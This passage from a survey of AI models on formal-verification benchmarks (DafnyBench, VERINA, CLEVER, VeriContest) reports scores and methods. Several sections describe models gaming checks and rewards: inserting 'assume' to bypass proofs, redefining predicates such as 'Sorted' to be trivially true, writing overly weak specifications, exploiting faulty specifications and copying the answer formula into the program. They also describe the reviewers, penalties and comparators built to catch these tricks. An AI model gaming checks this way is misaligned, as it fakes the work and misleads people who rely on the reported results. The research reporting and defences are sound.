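| October 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 as an agent | 95.4% | a held-out part | Ma and colleagues |

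### The 2024 experiment with newer models

In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues repeated the original DafnyBench experiment. They kept the prompts and the ten attempts with error messages, but doubled the maximum answer length because newer models write out more reasoning.

| Model | Success | Programs tried |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89.2% | 782 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.2% | 782 |
| Grok Code | 82.1% | 782 |
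| GLM-4.5 | 81.6% | 278 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.3% | 437 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 73.8% | 621 |
| GPT-5 | 72.0% | 768 |
| At least one of the seven | 96.8% | |

Four of the models tried only a random sample of the benchmark. GLM-4.5's score has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so its score on the full benchmark could easily be above Grok's or well below it. GPT-5 scored only 72% partly because its output often reached the length limit, and an attempt counted as a failure if three retries also reached it.

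Bursuc and colleagues describe the progress since 2024 as a rise from 68% to 96%, but this compares one model with seven. For the best single model, the rise was from 68% to 89%. Someone could build a system that runs all seven models and keeps any answer that Dafny accepts. It would need up to 70 attempts per program, though, and a false success by any of the models would count as a success for the whole system. (DafnyBench's original checks missed some changes to the programs.)

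### DafnyPro: pruning and hints

DafnyPro scored 86.2% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is impressive for a model from 2024. The model still returns the whole program, because inserting annotations separately is awkward when loops are nested or assertions belong in many places. A diff-checker then rejects any answer that changes the code. If the code is unchanged but Dafny rejects the annotations, DafnyPro tries to fix the answer by pruning (removing) invariants.

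An invariant that Dafny can't prove makes the whole program fail, even if the proof doesn't need it. One DafnyBench program searches part of an array for an element larger than any before it. If it finds none, it sets the result `p` to the last position after the loop has ended. In one attempt, the model wrote five invariants that were enough for the proof and a sixth that was false:

`invariant i == a.Length ==> p == a.Length - 1`

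When `i` reaches the end of the array, `p` is still 0, because the program changes it only after the loop. In a plain repair loop, the model could spend several attempts on this line. DafnyPro deletes every invariant that Dafny reports as unproved and runs Dafny again, repeating as needed. Here the remaining five invariants are enough. If pruning fails, DafnyPro restores the deleted lines, since the proof may need a corrected version of one of them.

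The third part is a library of eight hints that an expert wrote. They describe common obstacles in Dafny and don't refer to particular programs. The assertion that completed the proof of `only_once` is an example of one. Another hint concerns loops that use a recursive function, such as one that adds up the elements of an array. It recommends an assertion inside the loop:

`assert a[..i+1] == a[..i] + [a[i]];`

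In words, the first i + 1 elements are the first i elements followed by one more. This is obvious to a person, but Dafny may need it stated explicitly to connect the sum after a pass with the sum before it. DafnyPro gives the model the hints and the model's failed attempts, and the model selects what seems relevant.

*DafnyPro* also reports how much each change added. Subtracting these gains from the final scores gives the following steps:

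| Procedure | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Repair with Dafny's error messages | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| The same, after repairing 70 broken programs | 73.0% | 71.8% |
| With pruning | 76.2% | 74.8% |
| With hints | 86.2% | 85.7% |

The hints added 10 or 11 points, or roughly 80 programs, and pruning added about 3 points. The hints might help less on new programs; the paper doesn't say which programs the expert studied when writing them. It does show that a language model can write such a hint by comparing a failed attempt with the correct solution, but its example, `only_once`, is from DafnyBench. However, hints also helped on another benchmark, adding 13 to 34 points on a Dafny version of HumanEval.

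### AxDafny: a loop with notes

AxDafny has no hint library. Its model learns from its own mistakes on each program, in rounds that work as follows:

1. A language model, the proposer, writes a complete annotated program.
2. Two fixed checks compare the preconditions and postconditions with the originals and search for phrases that bypass the proof, such as `assume`. If either check fails, the offending lines go back to the proposer.
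3. Dafny runs. If it rejects the program, the proposer receives the error messages with their locations, and sometimes a counterexample.
4. If Dafny accepts the program, a reviewing model looks for cheating that the fixed checks would miss.
5. After an unsuccessful round, a model rewrites a set of running notes to include what the latest attempt taught. The next round starts with these notes and the full previous attempt, including its reasoning and the feedback on it.

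The review in step 4 is useful because a specification's meaning can change while its text stays the same. Suppose a sorting method has the postcondition `Sorted(a)`. If the proposer redefines `Sorted` to be true of every array, any program satisfies the postcondition. The notes in step 5 keep lessons from early rounds without filling the prompt with every failed program.

AxDafny verified 725 of the 782 programs (92.7%) with Gemini 3.1 Pro. With GPT-5.5, it verified 695 (88.9%) at the medium reasoning setting and 85.3% at the low setting. Most of the gains came in the first five rounds, by which time the score with Gemini was higher than GPT-5.5's final score at the low setting. Breen and colleagues allowed up to 20 rounds but report the gains over 15. The website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, lists the same system and score under the name *DafnyProver*.

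Breen and colleagues report a 6.5-point lead over the best earlier result, using DafnyPro as the comparison. Their lead is 3.5 points over Claude Opus 4.1, which had already reached 89.2% in the plain loop, although with weaker checks against cheating.

Some of the remaining failures are due to the task's rules. When Breen and colleagues let GPT-5.5 at the medium setting add its own helper lemmas, its score rose from 88.9% to 92.0%, a gain of about 24 programs.

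### Why did first attempts improve so little?

GPT-5.5 solved only about 54% of the programs in a single attempt, almost the same as Claude 3 Opus two years earlier. Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues (2025) report Claude's first-attempt score as 53.8% in *ATLAS*. They also trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, that slightly beat Claude on the first attempt but gained almost nothing from retries.

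The models differ much more in how many of their initial failures they later put right. For Claude 3 Opus this share is

(67.8 − 53.8) / (100 − 53.8) = 14.0 / 46.2 ≈ 30%.

| Model | One attempt | With feedback | Initial failures later solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, trained with ATLAS | 55.8% | 56.9% | 2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 53.8% | 67.8% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5, low reasoning | 54.1% | 85.3% | 68% |
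| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 54.6% | 88.9% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5% | 92.7% | 77% |

(For the last three models, the single attempts took place outside AxDafny. Breen and colleagues put the gain within the loop at 25 to 33 points.)

The low result for GPT-5.5 may be partly due to its reasoning settings or the prompt. But more reasoning hardly changed the results of its first attempts, though it added almost 4 points to the final score. It seems to have helped mainly with repairs.

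The table can't show whether the model or the procedure deserves the credit, because AxDafny changed both. Two other comparisons come closer:

- Bursuc and colleagues kept the procedure nearly the same and changed the model. The score rose by 21 points, from 67.8% with Claude 3 Opus to 89.2% with Claude Opus 4.1.
- *DafnyPro* kept the model and changed the procedure. After the repair of the broken programs, pruning and hints raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 13 points, from 73.0% to 86.2%.

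Better models and the tools built around them both raised scores, and the models seem to have mattered more. Claude Opus 4.1 in the plain loop scored slightly higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with DafnyPro. It is less clear how much AxDafny adds to a strong model, because Breen and colleagues did not run Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 in the plain loop, or test AxDafny on DafnyBench without its notes.

The latest results come from another procedure. Ma and colleagues let the model choose, at each of up to 20 turns, whether to verify its program, run it on an input, check it for forbidden changes or submit it. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 95.4% of the held-out programs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 90.7%.

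These scores are hard to compare with AxDafny's 92.7%. They are less precise because the test set was smaller. The task may also have been harder, because Ma and colleagues removed not only invariants and assertions, as DafnyBench does, but also calls to lemmas and the expressions that show why a loop or recursive function stops.

### Training smaller models

The highest scores all come from large commercial models. To use one, a company must send its code to the provider, and researchers can't repeat an experiment once the provider withdraws the model. *Learning from Mutants* (King and Koutavas, 2026) notes that early work with GPT-4 already can't be repeated for this reason. Small open models avoid both problems, but most were trained on little Dafny code.

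Poesia and colleagues made the task easier by having the model suggest one annotation at a time, without saying where it belongs. Their software tries each suggestion at every possible place and keeps the first that Dafny can prove. It repeats this up to five times. The weakness of such a search is that it must find some annotations before others. In the binary search program, the invariant that x is not in `a[..lo]` makes sense only if `lo` is a valid position, so Dafny would reject it until the search had found the invariant about the bounds.

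They also needed more training data. GPT-4o came up with ideas for programs, wrote the programs and extended them, and Dafny checked the results. This produced 699 programs for $10. Dafny fully verified only 46 of them, but the annotations it accepted in the others could also be used for training. Training Llama 3.1 8B on these programs alone raised its score from 15.7% to 27.7%, and adding 1,000 human-written programs raised it to 50.6%. Training on all of the human-written programs without the generated ones did not improve the score. The test set has only 83 programs, so the standard error of the best score is over 5 points.

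Bakšys and colleagues used large models to translate programming-contest problems with Python solutions into 2,751 verified Dafny programs. To catch weak specifications, they changed the expected output of a test case and used Dafny to check whether the wrong output still satisfied the specification. They then turned each program into several exercises, such as restoring its annotations or repairing a failed version, for about 19,000 exercises in total.

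*DafnyPro*'s training data consisted of 31,000 examples from larger models' attempts, including failed attempts paired with correct solutions. Some examples also included plain-language explanations of Dafny's error messages. The 14B model trained with these explanations did slightly worse on the first attempt than the one trained without them, but better after five. The best result came from using the model trained without explanations for the first three attempts and the one trained with them for the last two.

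King and Koutavas create training exercises by altering a correct invariant and keeping the altered version if Dafny rejects the program. In the summing loop, for example, they could change `0 <= i <= n` to `0 <= i < n`, which Dafny rejects. The model learns to restore the original invariant from the altered one and the error message. One correct program can supply many exercises. Invariants with several alterations were more useful for training than those with one.

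| Model | Score after training | Score before | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Poesia and colleagues) | 50.6% | 15.7% | 83 programs that need annotations, five search steps |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B (Bakšys and colleagues) | 56.9% | 32.4% | all 782 programs, ten attempts |
| Qwen2.5-7B (*DafnyPro*) | 68% | | 197 programs, five attempts with DafnyPro |
| Qwen3-14B (*DafnyPro*) | 70% | | 197 programs, five attempts with DafnyPro |
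| Gemma-4-E4B (King and Koutavas) | 50.8% | 8.1% | 472 programs, first attempt |
| Qwen3.5-4B (King and Koutavas) | 53.6% | 9.3% | 472 programs, first attempt |

The order of these scores is weak evidence of which training method is best. *DafnyPro* contrasts its 7B model's 68% with the 50% of Poesia and colleagues, but most of that gap may come from differences between the test sets. In the full benchmark, about 27% of the programs need no annotations. If the same is true of *DafnyPro*'s 197 programs, its 7B model solved about 56% of those that need them, which is much closer to Poesia and colleagues' 50.6%.

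King and Koutavas's 472 programs must also include few that pass unaided. Their software runs Dafny before asking the model for anything, so many such programs would have lifted the untrained scores well above 9%. On its first attempt, their best model did better than Claude 3 Opus, which solved about 37% of the programs that needed annotations, but the tasks differed because King and Koutavas asked only for loop invariants.

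### The verifier as a source of reward

All these small models learned by imitating correct answers. In reinforcement learning, a model instead makes its own attempts, and training makes the ones that earn a higher reward more likely. Dafny can provide this reward automatically, but a model may learn to earn it without doing the intended work.

*Re:Form* (2025) rewarded a model for writing specifications that Dafny could prove for a given program. The model wrote specifications so weak that almost any program would meet them. The researchers then added a reward that accounts for the specifications' logical strength.

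Models can exploit weak specifications even when they can't change them. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained models to write programs and proofs for specifications derived from APPS. The success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because the model found programs that met faulty specifications without solving the intended problems. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model respond to error messages, training raised the rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

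DafnyBench's annotation task is safer in this respect because the program is fixed, but a second problem remains. Tan used the same method as Ma and colleagues, in which the model makes several attempts at a task and training favours those that score above the group's average. If the reward is 1 for a verified program and 0 otherwise, the model learns nothing from a task when every attempt fails, because none scores above the average.

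Ma and colleagues therefore gave partial credit. They sort the proof obligations into categories, such as postconditions and loop invariants, and calculate

Ω = (sum of w · r) / (sum of w),

where r is the share of a category's obligations that the answer proves and w is the category's weight. For the annotation task, w is 1 for invariants, 0.5 for postconditions and 0.25 for the rest. They also take annotations from the original solution, hide them from the model and test whether its own annotations are strong enough to prove them.

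Take the binary search program again. Without annotations, one array access and one postcondition are unproved, and the original solution supplies two hidden invariants. Suppose that the model adds only the bounds on `lo` and `hi`. This proves the array access and one of the two invariants, but not the postcondition. Counting the hidden invariants in the invariant category, we get

Ω = (1 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0 + 0.25 · 1) / 1.75 ≈ 0.43.

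A complete proof has Ω = 1 and earns a bonus of 2, for a total of 3. Dafny would also accept a program containing `assume false`, but a penalty of 3 would bring its total down to −2, below that of any honest attempt.

On the held-out annotation tasks, this training raised the score of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from 67.4% to 76.7%. The pass-or-fail reward did almost as well, at 75.2%, presumably because the model already solved most tasks and so had successes to learn from. Partial credit helped far more when the model also had to write the code, raising the score from 66.1% to 93.5%, compared with 71.0% for the pass-or-fail reward.

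Imitating the original solutions lowered the model's annotation score to 60.9%. Ma and colleagues attribute the drop to finished proofs not showing which correction to try after a failed attempt. That explanation fits the results of larger models, where repair was important.

The scores after training are probably a little too high, because Ma and colleagues saved several versions of the model during training and reported whichever did best on the test programs. But the model also improved on annotation tasks from the Dafny version of HumanEval, which they did not use in training. Its score there rose from 54.5% to 70.0%.

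## How did code proofs in Lean go from a few per cent to nearly all?

In 2025, the best general-purpose model that Ye and colleagues tested proved 4.9% of VERINA's 189 tasks with one attempt at each. By October 2026, one AI system had settled all 189. Models had improved, and people had also changed how they used them. Earlier, a model wrote a whole proof and submitted it. Now it worked as an agent that ran Lean, read the output and split hard proofs into lemmas.

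The first large jump came in December 2025, when Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reported that Aristotle, the company's system for mathematical proof, had proved 160 of the 189 statements and refuted another 23. In May 2026, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art Across the Leading Formal Reasoning Benchmarks* reported a score of 100% for that company's system, Aleph, and said the VERINA team had confirmed it. In October, *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, by Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, reported that their system EasyProver had resolved all 189 tasks.

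### Proved or resolved

Each VERINA proof task is to prove that, for every input that satisfies the precondition, the program's result satisfies the postcondition. A mistake in the program or the specification can make this statement false and therefore unprovable. A system can still prove the negation, which is that some permitted input leads to a result that violates the postcondition. A task counts as proved if a system proves the statement, and as resolved if the system proves either the statement or its negation.

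Aristotle refuted the correctness statement for one VERINA program with a single counterexample. The program returns the k most frequent numbers in a list, and the counterexample was the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4 with k = 2. Both 4 and 1 occur twice, so they are the right answer in either order. But the postcondition requires tied numbers to come in the order in which they first appear in the list, which allows only 4, 1. The program presumably returned 1, 4. Harmonic blames the postcondition, not the program.

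(Aristotle confirmed the counterexample with `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and trusts the answer, so the kernel doesn't check every step. The rules in *Goedel-Code-Prover* exclude such proofs.)

Aristotle resolved 183 tasks (96.8%), proving 160 (84.7%) and refuting 23. Shanker (2025) announced the result to Lean users under the title *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*, although the 96.8% includes the refutations. If all 23 refutations are right, no system could have proved more than 166 (87.8%) of the 189 statements in that version of the benchmark.

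| Date | System | Proved | Refuted | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | o3, one attempt | 4.9% | | |
| December 2025 | Aristotle | 160 (84.7%) | 23 | 183 (96.8%) |
| March 2026 | Goedel-Code-Prover | 130 (68.8%) | 23 | 153 (81.0%) |
| May 2026 | Aleph | | | 100% (as reported) |
| October 2026 | EasyProver | | | 189 (100%) |

The resolved count measures a prover's skill better, because no prover can prove a false statement. The proved count shows how many programs are known to meet their specifications.

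Logical Intelligence does not say how many of Aleph's successes were refutations. On PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, it counted 15 flawed statements for which Aleph found counterexamples, suggested corrections and proved the corrected versions. Aleph's VERINA score may include similar cases.

The number of false statements is uncertain. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran several provers on VERINA in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* and found only 6 faulty tasks. Either their copy of the benchmark contained fewer mistakes than Harmonic's, or their provers missed some.

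### Splitting a goal into lemmas

Goedel-Code-Prover, from March 2026, is a small model with 8 billion parameters. It breaks the goal into lemmas, and the hardest lemmas into smaller ones, before it starts proving them.

The running example in *Goedel-Code-Prover* is a program that receives a list in which one number occurs once and all the others occur twice. It returns the number that occurs once. For 4, 7, 4, 1, 7 the answer is 1. The program has a helper function, `filterlist x nums`, that keeps only the elements of `nums` equal to x. The postcondition has three parts:

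- The list is not empty.
- `filterlist` applied to the result gives a list of length 1.
- Every number in the list is either the result or a number for which `filterlist` gives a list of length 2.

A natural way to split the proof is to use one lemma for the second part and one for the third. The first part follows directly from the precondition, because an empty list has no number that occurs once.

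To compare possible decompositions, the system calculates a score between 0 and 1. Call the goal G and the lemmas L₁ to Lₖ. The score is

S = v · r,

where v says whether the decomposition is valid and r says how much simpler it makes the problem.

The value of v is either 0 or 1. It is 1 only if Lean accepts a proof of G from the lemmas and if random testing, with up to 1,000 inputs, finds no counterexample to any lemma. Without the testing, v could be 1 for a proof that relies on a false lemma, such as one stating that some list is empty and also has a positive length. Every goal follows from such a lemma, but nobody could prove the lemma itself.

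For r, the system counts the operators in each statement. These include logical ones, such as "and" and "for every", and operations on data, such as taking the length of a list. Write d for this count. The system combines the counts for the lemmas into one number,

D = T · log(exp(d(L₁)/T) + … + exp(d(Lₖ)/T)),

and compares it with the count for the goal:

r = max(1 − D/d(G), 0).

When the constant T is small, D is close to the largest of the lemmas' counts, so a decomposition scores well only if its hardest lemma is much simpler than the goal. When T is larger, having many lemmas also lowers the score.

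In the example, the goal has 18 operators and the two lemmas have 7 and 8. With T = 1 for illustration,

D = log(e⁷ + e⁸) ≈ 8.31, and r = 1 − 8.31/18 ≈ 0.54.

If both lemmas pass the checks, S is 0.54. With T = 5, D would be about 11.0 and S about 0.39. A decomposition that only restated the goal as a lemma would have D = 18 and S = 0. S would also be 0 for a decomposition that contained a lemma with a known counterexample.

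Counting operators is a crude way to measure difficulty. The theorem that rotating a list by its own length leaves it unchanged has very few operators, yet automatic provers failed to prove it for years. The count works better for typical statements about programs. In about 90% of pairs made up of one VERINA task that the system proved and one that it didn't, the proved task had the better decomposition, as measured by an unnormalised form of the score. But r was 0 for all ten theorems of pure mathematics that people had already split into useful lemmas.

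At each step, the system picks the open goal with the most operators and tries to split it. It makes up to 128 attempts, and it stops early if there would be more than 32 open lemmas. On the three benchmarks, Lean rejected between 45% and 59% of the proposed splits because the lemmas did not imply the goal. The system then writes a proof for each remaining lemma and uses Lean's error messages to correct it, for up to 128 rounds.

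The final proof for the example has six lemmas and more than 130 lines. The first lemma states that `filterlist` finds as many copies of x as the library function `count`. Lean's library has theorems about `count` but none about `filterlist`, so linking the two lets the rest of the proof use those theorems.

The model learned from about 430,000 examples of splitting and proving generated by larger commercial models. Reinforcement learning, with S as the reward for splitting, then added only 1 to 3 points.

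| Prover | VERINA | CLEVER | AlgoVeri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Code-Prover, 32 runs | 68.8% | 54.0% | 62.3% |
| Best earlier neural theorem prover, 128 attempts | 24.3% | 25.5% | 23.4% |
| Best general-purpose model, 128 attempts | 19.6% | 23.6% | 18.2% |

*Goedel-Code-Prover* stresses that these comparisons do not use equal amounts of computing power. Most of the other provers wrote 128 separate proofs, whereas each of Goedel-Code-Prover's 32 runs could include over a hundred splits and many rounds of correction for every lemma. With a single run, it scored 29.1% on VERINA. The paper has no comparable figures for the computing power each prover used, so it can't show which would score higher with the same amount.

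Goedel-Code-Prover solved 48 of AlgoVeri's 77 tasks (62.3%), more than the 31 that Gemini 3 Flash had solved in Dafny. But Gemini also had to write the programs, while Goedel-Code-Prover was given programs that GPT-5.2 had written and people had checked.

### Writing the program and the proof together

*WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, April 2026) combines the methods of Dafny and Lean. A model writes an ordinary program with loops and invariants inside Lean, and an SMT solver proves as many of the resulting obligations as it can. The remaining obligations go back to the model as open Lean goals. The model proves them, or changes the program or its invariants if a goal looks impossible.

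Claude Opus 4.5 achieved the best result on VERINA, 74.1%, with sixteen independent agents working on each task for up to 32 turns. The same set-up solved 62.1% of a translated version of CLEVER.

The VERINA figure includes refutations, but of a stricter kind than Aristotle's. Since the model chooses the program, finding a mistake in one program would prove nothing about the task. The model has to show that no program could meet the specification. If P is the precondition and Q the postcondition, it must prove that

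there is an input x that satisfies P(x), and no result y satisfies Q(x, y).

If a specification requires a program to return the largest element of a list but does not exclude the empty list, no program can meet it, because the empty list has no elements. Aristotle's refutation of the k-most-frequent program does not show that the specification is impossible to meet, because a program that returned 4 before 1 would have satisfied the rule about ties. Three of the four leading models each proved that 12 VERINA specifications were impossible to meet, and the fourth proved this for 11. If the 74.1% includes all 12 impossibility proofs, Claude wrote a verified program for about 128 of the 189 tasks.

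Some specifications contain a formula that calculates the answer. For example, one is for a program that counts the numbers in an array below a threshold, and its postcondition includes a formula for that count. A model can copy the formula into the program, which makes the proof trivial. Gloeckle and colleagues added a second model to reject programs that relied on such formulas for the main computation, and GPT-5's score in one set-up fell from 75.1% to 51.9%.

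They suggest that the same weakness makes Aristotle's 96.8% hard to interpret. The objection applies less to that result, because Harmonic used the programs supplied with the benchmark, so Aristotle could not choose easier ones. Some proofs may still have been easy because the supplied program resembled its specification.

Gloeckle and colleagues also tried giving each proof obligation to a separate agent. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's score slightly, from 55.6% to 57.7%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.5's to 66.7%. Splitting was more useful for large proofs. After people had divided heapsort into three procedures and specified each one, Claude wrote and verified all three using 357 sub-agents. Quicksort and mergesort each still had one of their three procedures unproved.

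### EasyProver

EasyProver uses Anthropic's Fable 5, a commercial model, without further training. Its main agent can inspect Lean's goals, search the library, run tactics and start sub-agents.

A sub-agent might try a different proof strategy or work on one lemma. It starts with its own copy of the project and an empty conversation, and it can start sub-agents too. When it finishes, it returns only what it found, such as a proved lemma or a counterexample. This keeps dozens of failed attempts from filling up the limited amount of text the main agent can take in at once. The main agent doesn't wait for every sub-agent to finish, so it can abandon a hopeless plan early if one of them finds a counterexample. The hardest proofs took more than 300 sub-agents.

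Agents can also test many tactics on the same goal at once. The software returns a tactic that works and discards the others' error messages. In one case Ganguly and colleagues describe, the successful tactic was about 30 tokens long, while the output of all the trials came to about 30,000.

The software freezes the file up to the end of the statement to be proved, so no agent can change that statement. A separate program, Lean Comparator, then checks the finished file, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's own report of success. Comparator rejects any file that contains `sorry` or relies on an axiom outside a fixed list.

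| Benchmark | EasyProver resolved | Best earlier score for proofs alone |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 189 of 189 | 84.7% (Aristotle) |
| AlgoVeri | 77 of 77 | 62.3% (Goedel-Code-Prover) |
| NTP4VC | 597 of 600 | 3.0% (specialised provers, eight attempts) |
| CLEVER | 113 of 143 | 54.0% of 161 (Goedel-Code-Prover) |

The two columns count different things, so part of each gain may come from refutations. On NTP4VC that part is tiny, with 9 refutations against 588 proofs. EasyProver nearly finished every benchmark except CLEVER, where many specifications contain errors. Ganguly and colleagues left out 18 CLEVER tasks because they did not carry over to their newer version of Lean.

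The jump on NTP4VC is the most striking, because the benchmark least resembles a set of programming exercises. In *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions*, Xu, Luan and colleagues (2026) collected 600 verification conditions (another name for proof obligations). One such condition for the summing loop is that each pass preserves the equation for s. The conditions in NTP4VC are much longer, averaging 583 basic terms.

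Half of the conditions come from short but difficult programs, and half from C code that people had already verified, including parts of the Linux kernel and a memory allocator from the Contiki operating system. About 800 handwritten rules translate the conditions into Lean. Xu and colleagues removed the assertions and lemmas that people had added to help automatic provers, then selected the 600 conditions so that most would be hard. Five conventional automatic provers combined could prove 22% of them.

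The language models of the time did far worse than that, and the best of them scored 2.08% on a single attempt. As with the easy properties in miniCodeProps, older software without a language model did much better. With EasyProver, language models overtook the older software within a year.

Its nine refutations are odd, because every condition should be true, since each came from a project that had passed verification. Perhaps the translation into Lean or the removal of annotations went wrong in those cases.

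### All of VeriContest in 35 hours

VeriContest is larger than the other benchmarks and uses realistic Rust code. Its 1,007 problems come from programming contests, and each includes a Rust program and a specification for Verus. GPT-5.5 did best of the ten models tested in 2026, writing an acceptable Verus proof for 13.95% of the problems on the first attempt.

*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) translated VeriContest's programs and specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems. Three Claude Opus 5.5 agents working in parallel proved all of them in about 35 hours. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792. Lean accepted 944 of the proofs at the first official check, though the agents could test drafts without limit beforehand.

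One of the programs reverses the digits of a number. On each pass, its loop removes the last digit of `cur` and adds it to the end of `res`:

| | `cur` | `res` |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 123 | 0 |
| After pass 1 | 12 | 3 |
| After pass 2 | 1 | 32 |
| After pass 3 | 0 | 321 |

The specification defines the right answer with a recursive function, which we can call `rev`. It takes the same two numbers and moves one digit at a time, so that `rev(123, 0) = rev(12, 3)`, and it returns `res` when `cur` is 0. Claude's proof uses the invariant that `rev(cur, res)` always equals the expected answer. This holds at the start by definition, and each pass preserves it because the loop and `rev` take the same step. At the end `cur` is 0, so `rev(cur, res)` is `res`, which must therefore be the expected answer. If the reversed number is too large for a 32-bit integer, the program and the specification both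 give 0. Claude wrote the proof, about 150 lines, in roughly two minutes.

The change from 13.95% to 100% does not show that Lean is now easier for models than Verus, because GPT-5.5 had one attempt and no feedback, and Claude Opus 5.5 is a different model. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore gave Claude the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest known proofs, with up to ten rounds of error messages. It solved 49, including 18 on the first attempt. Claude may have seen some of those Verus proofs in training, since they had been public for months, whereas no Lean proofs of the theorems existed.

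The result also depends on the translation, because a specification that became weaker in Lean would be easier to prove. The benchmark's test cases confirmed 658 of the 1,007 translated specifications. Checks of another 211 found no mistakes, and nobody individually examined the remaining 138.

### The model or the procedure?

Ganguly and colleagues did not test the parts of EasyProver separately or compare it with Fable 5 using Lean as an ordinary tool, so it is not known how much of EasyProver's success is due to the model.

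Other experiments kept the model the same and changed the procedure. Sosso and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 on the 183 VERINA tasks they considered correct, once in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and once in Numina-Lean-Agent, which adds better search and a second model to consult. *P³* (2026) had an agent plan a program and its proof together before writing either. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) compared Fable 5 with and without extra software on 100 verification tasks.

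| Model | Simpler procedure | Fuller procedure | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.6%, whole proofs | 54.4%, after GPT-5.2 Pro had split the goals | VERINA, proof |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.1%, whole proofs | 44.9%, with splitting | VERINA, proof |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.3%, Claude Code | 86.9%, Numina-Lean-Agent | 183 VERINA tasks, proof |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.3%, plain agent | 72.0%, with joint planning | VERINA, program and proof |
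| Fable 5 | 96%, plain agent | 100%, FORALL-LEAN-AGENT | 100 other tasks |

The extra software helped most where the simpler procedure was writing whole proofs. It added less for models that already worked as agents, and Fable 5 had almost no room left to improve. Fable 5 may therefore be able to settle most of VERINA without EasyProver. The choice of basic agent can still matter a great deal. With the same extra software, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 100 tasks in one coding agent, Codex, but only 67 in another, OpenCode.

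Letting a model use Lean while it works seems to have made the biggest difference, but only for models that were strong enough. In 2025, the best VERINA score was just 20.1%, even after 64 rounds of error messages. In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, general-purpose models, including the newer Claude Opus 4.6, wrote up to 128 whole proofs per task without feedback, and none scored above 19.6%. But the older Opus 4.5 proved 136 tasks when it could run Lean in Claude Code, with three attempts at each.

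The VeriContest project shows the effect of the model most clearly, because Serbanuta and colleagues gave nine models the same tools and the same ten theorems. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, failed in all 43 attempts. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, succeeded in 48 of 50.

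## What can make a score misleading?

A verifier guarantees only that a proof establishes its formal statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes the steps that lead to a published score. Someone states a problem in words and translates it into Lean, a model writes a proof, Lean's kernel checks the proof, and a script adds up the successes. Even when the kernel checks every proof correctly, the score can mislead if the formal statement is wrong, the script accepts an answer to a different task, or the model saw the solution in training.

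### Faulty specifications in CLEVER

In the first stage of CLEVER's full task, a model must match a hidden reference specification. In the second, it must write a program and prove that the program meets the reference. Sosso and colleagues repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5.4 in Codex, and the open model Kimi K2.5 in OpenHands. An agent could report that a task was impossible if it gave an argument or a counterexample. The agents did this so often that the test became an audit of the benchmark.

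The audit found faults in 80 of the 161 reference specifications. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. The list is based on Claude's runs, but GPT-5.4 and Kimi between them also reported benchmark faults in 77 of the 81 cases (the 80 specifications and one faulty helper function). Earlier random testing had flagged only 18 tasks, so benchmarks checked only in this way may contain many more faults than are known.

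Task 49 is to compute the remainder when 2ⁿ is divided by p. For n = 5 and p = 7 the answer is 4, because 32 = 4 · 7 + 4. Division by 0 has no remainder, so the specification should ask for the right result r only if p is positive. In simplified form, it should be

`0 < p → r = 2^n % p`

where `→` means "implies" and `%` gives the remainder. The reference has "and" instead:

`0 < p ∧ r = 2^n % p`

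| n | p | With "implies" | With "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | r must be 4 | r must be 4 |
| 3 | 5 | r must be 3 | r must be 3 |
| 5 | 0 | any r is allowed | no r is allowed |

The two versions differ only when p is 0, but the proof has to cover every input. No result satisfies the second version when p is 0, so no program can meet the reference.

A model that writes the correct specification also fails the first stage. CLEVER treats two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs meet both for all inputs. An ordinary remainder program meets the version with "implies" but not the one with "and", so no proof of equivalence exists. A model that made the same mistake as the reference would pass this stage, because no program would meet either specification. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind, on tasks 67 and 160.

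Fifteen of the 80 faulty references contain this confusion between a condition on the input and a requirement, and another 12 are missing parentheses. In 21 cases, the specification is based on a misreading of the English description.

Some faults make a task easier. In task 72, the program should check whether a list reads the same in both directions and has a sum within a given limit. The reference specifies when the answer must be false but not when it must be true, so a program that always answers "false" satisfies it. In task 94, the program should find the largest prime number in a list and add up its digits, but the reference uses the smallest. A model can prove a program correct against either reference even though the program doesn't do what the task description requires.

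Claude proved programs correct for 34 of the 81 faulty tasks. It succeeded on 13 of the 17 in which the fault weakened the specification, but only 21 of the other 64. A benchmark that tests only programs and proofs would count all 34 as successes. CLEVER's official rule excludes nearly all of them because it also requires the model's own specification to match the reference.

### What the agents could do

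The official rule gives the agents low scores:

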